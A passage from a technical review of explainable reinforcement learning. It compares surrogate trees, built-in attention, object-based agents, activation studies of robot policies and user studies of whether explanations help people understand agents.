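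A surrogate can also earn the same return as the agent while acting differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a network balances a pole by smoothly varying the force on a cart. The surrogate tree switches rapidly between a few fixed forces, which might affect the motor of a real cart, yet it kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes.

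Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and agreement as secondary, which makes sense for choosing a controller but not an explanation. Regression shows a similar mismatch between agreement and performance. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the data less well than the network did.

### Same actions, different reasons

Suppose two policies play Pong. One moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, and the other towards the height of the opponent's paddle. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball, so the two heights are nearly always the same. The next table gives invented heights, measured from the bottom of the screen.

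| Situation | Own paddle | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Policy that follows the ball | Policy that follows the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play | 40 | 60 | 60 | Up | Up |
| Normal play | 40 | 25 | 25 | Down | Down |
| Opponent frozen | 70 | 60 | 20 | Down | Down |
| Opponent frozen | 40 | 60 | 20 | Up | Down |

Only the last state tells the policies apart. If p is the height of the agent's own paddle, b the ball's and e the opponent's, they choose opposite directions exactly when

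(b − p)(e − p) < 0

which means that the agent's paddle is between the other two heights. Separating the cues isn't enough, as the third row shows.

Suppose the teacher follows the opponent and someone fits a tree to the teacher's play. As with INTERPRETER's Pong program, the tree could test either the ball's height or the opponent's. If it tests the ball's, it can agree with the teacher in every recorded state and earn the same return, yet still be wrong about what the teacher follows. DAgger wouldn't correct this, because the opponent also follows the ball when the tree plays.

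Real Pong agents have this problem. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) measured a correlation of 99.6% between the two heights during random play. A trained DQN agent easily beat the opponent in the normal game but couldn't return the ball when the researchers hid the opponent. Maps of what mattered to the agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested it was aiming past the opponent. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a PPO agent that moved down and missed the ball when the opponent was invisible.

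A screen with no opponent is unfamiliar, so the agent might fail for that reason alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) makes a smaller change, editing the game's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball approaches. The paper still cautions that a drop in performance could come from a general inability to adapt. Movement towards the frozen paddle in states like the last row of the table would be stronger evidence that the agent relies on the opponent's position, because a general inability to adapt doesn't predict that movement.

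Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, tested the general argument with policies whose behaviour they could compare exactly. In their simulation, a taxi has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 networks on the same expert's actions, changing only the random starting weights. They then used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically.

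Gradient-based scores ranked the input features differently for many of these 82 networks, with fuel second for some and third for others. This is fairly weak evidence that the networks act for different reasons, because the changes in rank were often small and the scores also covered states that the policies never reach. Changing the task gave clearer results. The table shows, for five of these policies, the probability of completing a larger number of jobs.

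| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

Any of these policies would be a perfect surrogate for any other in the original task, with 100% agreement and the same return. But anyone who used policy 2 to predict whether policy 1 could handle seven jobs would be wrong.

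Research on language models has found a similar gap. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models on yes-or-no questions. They measured how well one model's confidence predicted another's, then deleted sentences from the prompts and compared the effects. The median r², the share of variation that two models have in common, was 0.72 for confidence but 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. The gap narrowed or reversed when they took the correct answers into account, so models that give similar answers don't always rely on different parts of the prompt.

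### Is the original still needed?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a surrogate either is wrong about the original model in some cases or can replace it. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust it.

Rudin also objects that even a nearly perfect copy may use different features from the original. COMPAS is a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. The two heights in Pong present the same problem.

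The objection about features is convincing, but we don't always have to choose between a wrong surrogate and an unnecessary original. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reviews surrogates that give the same output as the original for every possible input, though how hard this is to achieve depends heavily on the types of model. Even then, a tree and a network could compute the same outputs in different ways. For image-based agents, the original may also remain necessary. ReShap's Atari trees can't choose an action until a neural network has turned the frame into 16 features.

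One reply to Rudin is to accept the second option and use the surrogate instead of the network. The teacher's reasons then no longer matter, because the surrogate's rules select the actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* has this aim. Replacing the network would suit LunarLander, where the logistic regression outperforms its teacher and uses physical measurements. It works less well for Ms. Pac-Man, where the tree would still depend on an unreadable encoder, and it doesn't help an investigator who needs to know why the original network caused an accident.

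Another reply is to report where the surrogate differs from the teacher. Running the teacher takes little compute, so a system could run both and withhold the surrogate's explanation whenever their actions differ. For the LunarLander tree and its DQN teacher, this would leave 22% of states without an explanation. The remaining explanations would at least be for the action the teacher takes, but they might still give the wrong cue.

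The choice of states to compare also matters. Dahlin and colleagues checked agreement in MountainCar, which has two inputs, on an even grid of 100 positions by 100 speeds, including combinations that the teacher might never reach. Such a grid is impractical for an Atari agent with 28,224 inputs.

The most modest reply is to use the surrogate only to predict the agent's behaviour. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a tree trained with DAgger in roughly this way. The tree represents the agent's behaviour, and a language model writes explanations from it.

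The wording of those explanations therefore matters. Agreement between the surrogate and the agent can support the claim that the agent usually moves up when the ball is above its paddle, but not that it moves up because the ball is there. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports practitioners' complaints that surrogates merely repeat what the agent did. On this reading, surrogates can be trusted only to do that, and only in states similar to those tested.

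### What a proof about the surrogate covers

Verification is one of the main reasons to build a surrogate. But a proof about a surrogate tree, such as the toy Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues, covers only the tree, and the network it imitates may still fail.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained simulated drones to find three targets on a 20×20 grid while exchanging short messages. The drones received 14 measurements, not images. Decision trees trained to imitate the drones' neural networks agreed with them in 78.2% of states when given only those measurements. With 50 features that the researchers designed by hand, agreement rose to 97.9% for a team of five drones. Each tree had about 1,800 tests.

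Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events, and checked 18 requirements. The model met 16 of them, including all five on safety. For example, the calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The model failed the other two requirements, one to find all the targets within 200 steps at least half the time and one on dividing up roles.

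To see what this implies for the networks, suppose that a tree and a network start from the same position and meet the same chance events. They behave identically until they first disagree. If they disagree in a share ε of states, the chance of any disagreement in H steps is at most Hε. This gives the bound

p_network ≤ p_tree + Hε = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. The bound is this high because 97.9% agreement still allows about four disagreements per episode, and in principle any one of them could cause a collision. To guarantee a collision risk below 1%, the tree could disagree with the agent only about once in 28,600 decisions, but the real trees disagreed about once in 48.

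Farooq and Iqbal therefore also simulated the networks directly for 10,000 episodes:

| Event | Verified model | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Crossing the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe distance throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| All targets found | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture of a target | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety results are close, probably because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were within two cells of each other. Most occurred when a drone had at least three others in communication range, which may explain the larger differences in how well the drones found targets.

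This is reassuring about the networks, but only because of the simulation, which didn't need the trees. Farooq and Iqbal say that they verified an abstraction, not the networks. The PRISM model also differs from the trees, because it adds some random actions and estimates neighbouring drones' behaviour from recorded flights. The calculated probabilities would be more useful if the drones flew with the trees instead of the networks.

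Gross and colleagues avoid the gap between surrogate and teacher by checking the network itself. Their program runs the network on each state the agent can reach and builds a model from the resulting actions. This works for a taxi on a small grid, where even the full model has only 72,064 states, but an agent that plays from images can reach far too many frames to check.

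## Which methods fit neither side, or both?

Outcome explanation and policy mimicry both start from a trained network that people can't read. Some researchers instead build the agent so that people can read at least part of it, which leaves less to explain afterwards. Others keep the network but show clips of its play or study its internal activity, without giving reasons for an action or producing a copy of the network. Some methods use a surrogate to explain single actions, so they belong on both sides.

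### Attention inside the agent

A saliency map estimates from outside the agent which parts of a frame matter. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an Atari agent that produces a map as it plays. The agent receives each frame only through a few weighted averages, and the weights form the map.

The agent's first layers turn each frame into a grid of 27×20 cells. Each cell has a key K, which helps the agent find it, and a value V, which holds the information the agent can retrieve. The agent's memory produces four queries. For each query q, the agent compares q with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values:

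A(i, j) = exp(q·K(i, j)) ÷ Σ exp(q·K(k, l)), summing over all cells (k, l)

answer = Σ A(i, j) V(i, j), summing over all cells (i, j)

The weights A form the attention map. The agent gets all its information about the current frame from the four answers, which together contain 736 numbers, compared with almost 100,000 in the grid of values. Averaging would discard the locations of things in the frame, so each key and value also includes a code for its cell's position.

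This restriction did not lower scores overall. Across 57 games, the attention agent's median score was 407% of human level, compared with 285% and 45% for two agents without attention. Results varied enormously between games. In Chopper Command, the attention agent reached only 12%, while both of the others exceeded 5,800%.

Mott and colleagues checked the maps by zeroing every weight smaller than a tenth of the largest. Scores in four games did not get worse, so the agent was taking little information from the dark areas. They also pasted an extra fish into Seaquest at a position where no fish had appeared in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the picture, so the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again.

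The map is still less exact than it looks. Judging by the layer sizes in the paper, each cell draws on a patch of the frame about 36 pixels wide, and the early layers have a memory that passes information between neighbouring cells. A cell may therefore be bright because of something next to it or something that happened earlier. Mott and colleagues also describe "tripwires" in Breakout, points on the ball's path where attention settles and which the ball crosses just before the agent moves. Atrey and colleagues would want to test this kind of claim about behaviour by changing the game.

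In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019), Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues made a smaller change to the standard Atari network. Their module multiplies the features in each cell by a weight but does not average them. In six games, the agent scored about as well as the ordinary network or better, with 624 against 618 in Breakout and 6,634 against 6,949 in BeamRider. When they summed the features over all cells, scores fell in every game, probably because the agent lost the objects' positions. Without the sum, however, later layers can amplify features that had a low weight, so a dark area on the map of weights may still matter.

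Built-in attention gives a partial outcome explanation. It shows where the agent got its information for this action, but not how later layers turn that information into the action.

### Agents that work with named objects

A bottleneck can also consist of things that people have names for. The agents in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, called SCoBots, choose an action in three steps:

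frames → objects → relations → action

The first step lists the objects with their positions, sizes and colours. The second applies functions chosen by people, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. The third uses the results to pick an action. The first step can be an opaque network, because a user can compare its list with the screen. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) points out that the third step, by contrast, must itself be readable.

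A decision tree would be readable, but a network is easier to train, so the researchers trained a small network to select actions and then distilled it into a tree. SCoBots therefore contain a case of policy mimicry, with the small network as the teacher. The tree could still rely on different inputs from the teacher, but this problem is narrower than usual because both receive the same named inputs.

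SCoBots roughly matched or outperformed ordinary image-based agents in nine Atari games. However, OCAtari supplied the objects in these experiments, so the agents did not have to find them in the images.

The main advantage is that people can change what information the agent can use. Removing the distance between the two paddles from a Pong agent's inputs corrected its habit of following the opponent's paddle. People can also turn a relation into an extra reward, for example by penalising distance from the ball. SCoBots explain both why the agent chose an action and how it behaves in general, as long as the tree makes the decisions and the list of objects is right.

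### Trees trained directly on reward

A tree doesn't need a teacher at all. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DTPO, which works as follows:

1. Start with a tree that has a single leaf and gives every action the same probability.
2. Play 10,000 steps and estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected.
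3. Adjust the probabilities in the recorded states to favour the actions that turned out well.
4. Fit a new tree to the adjusted probabilities, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 1,500 rounds in all, and return the tree that did best when it always took its most probable action.

Each round refits the whole tree, so a later round can correct a bad split near the top. A neural network helps estimate how well actions turned out, but it is not part of the final policy.

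Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, limiting the trees to 16 leaves. VIPER had the higher average return in ten tasks and DTPO in seven. These four show the main pattern:

| Task | VIPER's teacher | VIPER's tree | DTPO's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Navigation in three dimensions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.3 |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
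| Pendulum | −154 | −207 | −628 |

A surrogate usually fails when its teacher fails, and training the surrogate on reward avoids this. But copying a good teacher can work much better than training from scratch.

Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, keeps a single tree and adjusts it with gradients. It uses yes-or-no tests to choose the agent's actions and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient, much as Maier and colleagues later did for the Atari console. The trees had about 50 nodes on average. The table compares SYMPOL with a tree up to eight levels deep that copied a neural network, and with an ordinary network.

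| Task | SYMPOL | Copied tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

Marton and colleagues say that SYMPOL has no "information loss", because people read the same tree that training produced. It can still play worse than a network, as it did on LunarLander.

The best evidence that reading such a tree is useful comes from a small grid world in which the agent has to walk around lava to reach a goal. The goal was always in the same corner during training. The trained tree solved the task every time, but none of its tests checked for the goal. It followed a wall and avoided stepping into lava. Marton and colleagues concluded that it hadn't learned the real task, and it did get stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree checked for the goal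 and solved the altered grids.

A saliency map could have suggested the same hypothesis, but here the tests in the tree are the whole policy, so nothing else could have guided the agent. With a directly trained tree, a reader can answer both questions about the tree itself, but neither about an existing network. The tree also needs readable inputs, and Vos and Verwer left out image-based tasks because each feature would be a single pixel.

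### Choosing which moments to show

Watching an agent play is the simplest way to find out what it does, but most of a long game is uneventful. HIGHLIGHTS selects moments by how much the choice of action matters:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), with the maximum and minimum over all actions a

If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, HIGHLIGHTS gives each state the same weight as VIPER does, but uses it to choose clips to show a person instead of training examples for a decision tree.

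The score depends on the agent's own estimates. If an agent hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous, its Q-values there may be nearly equal, and the summary will then leave out one of the moments the viewer most needs to see. The highest-scoring moments may also be very similar to each other.

Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, look for variety instead. Their method, REACT, doesn't search recorded games. It places the agent in different starting positions, lets it act, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to find the starting positions that lead to the most informative runs. It measures how much of the environment a run covers, how far its path is from those of the other runs, and how certain the agent was:

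C = average of π(a|s) over all the steps in the run

A low value means that the agent often hesitated between actions, but a short hesitation hardly affects the average. If an agent gives its action a probability of 0.99 on 990 steps and 0.5 on the other ten, C is still 0.985. REACT also rewards a run for having a different certainty from the others, so an unusually confident run can score as highly as an unusually hesitant one.

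By the measures Altmann and colleagues chose, REACT produced better demonstrations in grid worlds than random starting positions did. In continuous control tasks, it was most useful for agents early in training. Altmann and colleagues call their scoring function a "surrogate", but it stands in for a human judge of the clips and doesn't imitate the agent.

Summaries of this kind answer neither question. They describe the whole policy, as a surrogate does, but they give the viewer no reasons and no rule to apply to a new state. The viewer has to infer both from a handful of examples.

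### Maps and features inside the network

Researchers can look at the numbers inside an agent's network instead of watching what the agent does. One approach is to record the activity of a hidden layer for thousands of frames and use the t-SNE algorithm to draw each frame as a point on a plane, with frames that produce similar activity placed close together. Mnih and colleagues tried this on an Atari agent in 2015, and *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) studied such maps in more depth.

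If two very different screens end up side by side on the map, the network may be treating them as the same kind of situation. But the map doesn't show what they have in common, so someone has to propose an answer and test it. The clusters also don't provide a rule for choosing actions.

*Understanding RL Vision*, the study that made a CoinRun agent partly blind to buzzsaws, also used internal features to explain individual estimates of success. The researchers combined the channels of the third of five convolutional layers into a few features and calculated how much each raised or lowered the estimate. In one frame, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the agent's own crouching figure activated the buzzsaw feature.

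These are outcome explanations of a sort, but they explain the value estimate rather than the action. Both errors lasted one step and did not affect the agent's actions.

The researchers could find readable features only in agents that had trained on many different levels. They trained two agents for each number of levels, and two researchers rated the features of each agent. These are the averages:

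| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

They suggest that variety forces a network to learn general features, which are easier to recognise than memorised details. If so, agents trained on Atari games, which are nearly the same every time, should be particularly hard to interpret. The ratings were subjective, and the two researchers' figures for one agent trained on 100 levels were 52.5% and 8.75%. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

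An agent may also recognise an object without trying to reach it. The coin feature raised the estimate of success, but the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so the agent could have been pursuing either the coin or the end of the level. When other researchers later moved the coin, CoinRun agents generally carried on to the end of the level.

### Replacing a robot's internal activity

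In 2026, several groups applied similar methods to vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers train these policies largely by imitation of recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Imitation training directly optimizes a network to reproduce the demonstrated movements, so the results may not carry over to agents that learned from reward.

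Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study that first appeared in March, asked whether such a policy looks for the right object or repeats a movement tied to the object's position in training. They recorded the policy's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it completed task A. Then they gave it a different scene and the instruction for task B, and overwrote its activations at every step with those from task A. To see which task the resulting movement resembled, they compared directions:

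Δ = cos(movement, movement in A) − cos(movement, movement in B)

A positive Δ means the movement was closer to task A. The main results leave out near-ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Policy | Trials | Movement followed task A | Task B completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
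| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

For π0.5, the injected activations reproduced the other task's movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Near-ties hardly affect this figure because they made up only 0.3% of steps. X-VLA's figure was 99.8%, but this is much less informative because near-ties made up 60% of its steps. GR00T's figure falls from 57.0% to 6.7% when the comparison uses the velocity of the robot's hand.

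Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies contain motor programs tied to fixed coordinates. The 99.6% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In π0.5, they replaced the activations in the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements, at all 50 positions from which the policy computes its next actions, which left very little of the network to respond to the new scene. Activations so close to the output would probably encode a particular movement even in a policy that had located the object correctly. Random activations of the same size had only a chance-level effect. This rules out general disruption, but not the possibility that the replaced activations simply encoded a movement the policy had already chosen.

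Tests on a real robot arm raise the same problem. Injected activations made the arm perform the other task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, compared with none of 49 trials without injection. Grant and colleagues then moved the object by 10 to 15 cm. With injection, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without injection, it went to the new position, so the policy wasn't just repeating a memorised path. Other researchers found that moving objects slightly in simulation cuts π0.5's success rate to at most 38%, so the policy is fragile, but the injection tests don't explain why.

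The experiments with instructions are easier to interpret. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time with no instruction. Yet a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from each policy's activations with over 99% accuracy. The policies therefore contained information about the instruction that often had little influence on their actions. Likewise, finding information about a ball or a ghost in an Atari agent's hidden layers would not prove that the agent uses it.

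Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, look for smaller pieces that matter. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations h as a long list of features z, of which only a few are active at once, and then reconstructs h from them. Jin and colleagues rank the features by how sharply they change at key moments, such as when the gripper closes. They then weaken or strengthen selected features to get an edited list z′ and add only the resulting difference to the activations:

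h′ = h + decode(z′) − decode(z)

The results depended on the policy. In OpenVLA, changing a single feature could measurably reduce the robot's success rate. In π0.5, such changes had little effect on the part that processes images and language, but changing almost any set of highly ranked features made the part that generates movements fail.

Even reconstructing the activations without editing them could make the policy fail. In one OpenVLA layer, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation, but using it lowered the success rate from 68% to zero. Small errors changed which movement the policy selected, and the robot often stopped and never recovered. As with surrogates, a very close numerical match didn't guarantee similar performance.

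*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) changes the network's inputs rather than the network itself. The method divides a task into phases, replaces one type of input during a phase, such as the wrist camera's image, and lets the robot continue. It then uses Shapley values to measure how much each type of input contributed to success in each phase. The most important type changed between phases in 25 of 30 tasks. This explains an outcome in the everyday sense, why the robot succeeded or failed, but not why it chose a particular movement. The studies that edit activations do not directly answer either of the two main questions. They test which parts of the network affect behaviour, which could help to check other methods' answers.

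### Turning a surrogate's path into words

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* combines policy mimicry and outcome explanation. A language model writes explanations from a surrogate tree. To explain an action, the method gives it only the tests along the tree's path for the current state.

The researchers tried this in a simulated search-and-rescue task, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Suppose the engineer goes east, where there is both rubble and an unexplored room, either of which could be the reason. If the tree's path tests only whether rooms are unexplored, the explanation can be that the engineer is searching and ignoring the rubble for now.

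The agents followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew the true reason for every action, which they could not have known for a neural network. They graded 20 GPT-4 explanations of ambiguous moves by agents that put searching before rescuing. When GPT-4 received the tree's path, 90% of the explanations identified the strategy correctly. None did when it received recorded states and actions instead, or no information about the agent's behaviour, because it assumed the agents put rescuing first. A newer language model might make better use of the recorded states and actions.

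The path helped less with the agent's immediate goal, which only 35% of the same explanations identified correctly. It also contains only the tests that led to the current action, so it gives little information about what comes next. When agents that put rescuing first were about to reach a goal, GPT-4 predicted their next action correctly in 40% of cases from its path-based explanations, but in 75% from those based on recorded states and actions.

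These results show that a language model can turn a path through the tree into a fairly accurate account when the tree represents the agent well. A small tree can represent a few hand-written rules much more easily than it can represent a neural policy, and the paper acknowledges that nothing guarantees a match with the agent's real decision process. The tree also can't take images as input, so the method would first need object features to explain an Atari agent. A mistake in those features could lead to a fluent explanation of something that wasn't on the screen.

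## Which explanations help people understand an agent?

An explanation can be faithful to an agent and still be useless to people. Researchers test whether explanations help by showing them to people and giving them a task. Explanations have helped people most with finding a planted flaw and working out an agent's goal. There is much less evidence that they help people predict an agent's next action or choose the better of two agents.

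These tasks measure understanding, because people's answers can be right or wrong. Satisfaction is how good people say an explanation is, and trust is how far they would rely on the agent. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, aim for "appropriate trust", which matches what the system can do, so a good explanation of a bad agent should make people trust the agent less.

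### Finding a flawed agent

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents that played almost identically. One relied on hint pixels that showed an expert's moves, and the other learned from the game itself. The students said which agent had the more robust strategy, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

Olson and colleagues gave a similar task to 60 people who were not experts in machine learning. The participants played Space Invaders for five minutes, watched two agents play a full game each, and said which one was malfunctioning. The faulty agent could not see its own ship. The participants then studied 20 frames, ten from each agent, each next to a counterfactual frame with the differences highlighted. Half of the participants saw generated counterfactuals, and half saw the closest real frame in which the agent had acted differently.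 For each pair of frames, participants ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. After seeing a chart of their ticks, they answered the original question again.

| Explanation | People | Right before | Right after | "Can't tell" before | "Can't tell" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, Breakout | 31 | 11 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Generated frames, Space Invaders | 30 | 17 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
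| Nearest real frames, Space Invaders | 30 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 7 |

The Breakout study had no group that watched the videos twice without maps, so a second viewing may have helped a little. But the students generally said they had changed their minds because one agent was watching "the green dots". The maps did not convince everyone who read them correctly. With the maps, 21 students said the faulty agent mainly used the hint pixels, but only 18 chose the other agent as more robust.

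The Space Invaders study is stronger because both groups had the highlights and the chart, and only the method of producing the counterfactual frames differed. With generated frames, 60% of participants also identified the flaw, which nobody in that group had done from the videos. In the real frames, the ship had often moved, which hid the flaw. Olson and colleagues say at one point that both kinds of frame significantly improved success, but their figures show that success fell with the real ones. Realism evidently did not matter most, since a separate group of 30 people had rated the generated frames as less realistic than real ones.

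Both studies used extreme flaws, and participants in the second knew that one agent was faulty. People shown the generated frames only had to notice that the faulty agent's ship never moved. Olson and colleagues also considered other kinds of blindness, but several were obvious without any explanation. For example, an agent that could not see half the screen played only in the other half.

### Working out what an agent wants

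Agents that work properly but have different aims are harder to tell apart. For their 2021 study, Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents: one with the usual rewards, one rewarded only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They showed 133 people a summary of each agent's play in five short clips. Some summaries used random clips, and others used clips picked by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar ones. Half of the participants also saw LRP saliency maps laid over the clips.

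Participants selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and lost points for wrong choices. In a second task, they chose which of two agents should play on their behalf. The satisfaction ratings in the table are from the first task, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for objects | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
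| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | No | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Choosing better clips clearly helped people identify the important objects, but adding saliency maps did not. With random clips, the maps may have lowered scores. A one-sided test of whether they raised scores gave a p-value of 0.965, and a value so close to 1 means that the results point strongly in the opposite direction. Perhaps the highlights led people to select more objects, including wrong ones.

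The maps may have helped people describe the agents in writing. With HIGHLIGHTS clips, the average score for these descriptions was 2.13 with the maps and 1.50 without them, mainly because people noticed that the agents concentrated on the area around Pac-Man. But chance alone would produce a difference that large about 9% of the time. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what mattered.

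In 2023, Huber and colleagues ran a similar study of GANterfactual-RL, again with three Pac-Man agents that had different rewards. The 81 participants in the analysis saw five still frames per agent. Two of the three groups could also move a slider that gradually turned each frame into a counterfactual. Participants earned a point for each agent if they identified the object that was most important to its strategy. The average score was 0.80 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL.

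This is good evidence that counterfactual frames can convey an agent's aims, though the gain may be somewhat inflated. Each group began with 30 people. The researchers excluded nobody from the group without counterfactuals, two from the second group and seven from the GANterfactual-RL group. One reason for excluding people was that they never looked at the counterfactuals, which could not apply to the first group, so the GANterfactual-RL group may have been left with more attentive people.

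The gain is also surprising because, in automatic tests, for about half of the frames that GANterfactual-RL generated, these agents did not choose the action in the caption. Perhaps people can still learn something true about an agent's aims, such as that ghosts matter to it, from a frame that is wrong about its next move.

### Reward bars and combined explanations

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared saliency maps with reward decomposition in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They built a simple strategy game for an agent whose input was a stack of seven 40×40 images. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, followed the agent through 14 decisions. Each saw saliency maps, bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, both or neither, and then described how the agent made its decisions.

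People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. There was also a significant difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also helped people notice a fault that was hard to see in the agent's play. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its allies at random, and it still expected penalties for this after the random moves had stopped. Only eight people noticed, and all of them had seen the bars. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and 10 of them had seen saliency maps. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the maps therefore had a different strength, but about half of all participants saw them, so 10 out of 15 could easily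 be chance.

Amitai and colleagues also found that two explanations worked better than one. They tested COViz, which shows what would have happened after the agent's second-best action, on three highway-driving agents with different rewards. Participants watched four situations per agent and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized, such as the one for driving fast or the one for changing lanes. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people each tried three types. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7.

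| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction, first study | Satisfaction, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | Not tested | 5.40 | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% | 4.90 | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% | 5.29 | 5.04 |

Combining COViz with reward bars was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped there, but that can't explain the first study's result. The example question in Amitai and colleagues' paper has two possible answers, so guessing should give about 50%. Unless the survey offered more options, only the combination did better than guessing, although Amitai and colleagues describe each explanation alone as better than guessing too.

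The result may not carry over directly to agents that act from images, since the highway agents did not.

### Choosing the better agent

In the 2021 Pac-Man study, HIGHLIGHTS clips without saliency maps significantly improved people's choices between agents. Adding maps seemed to help only with random clips, and that gain was not quite significant.

In the 2023 study, people also had to choose which agent they would use to score more points or to survive longer. Neither type of counterfactual made a significant difference to these choices, even though both groups had scored higher than the control group at identifying the agents' aims. Huber and colleagues think participants didn't know enough about the game. Chasing blue ghosts earns so many points that a more reckless agent can outscore one that survives longer, but people often assume that the longer-surviving agent will score more. Someone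 who recognises that one agent avoids ghosts and another hunts them can therefore still choose the wrong one.

### Predicting the next action

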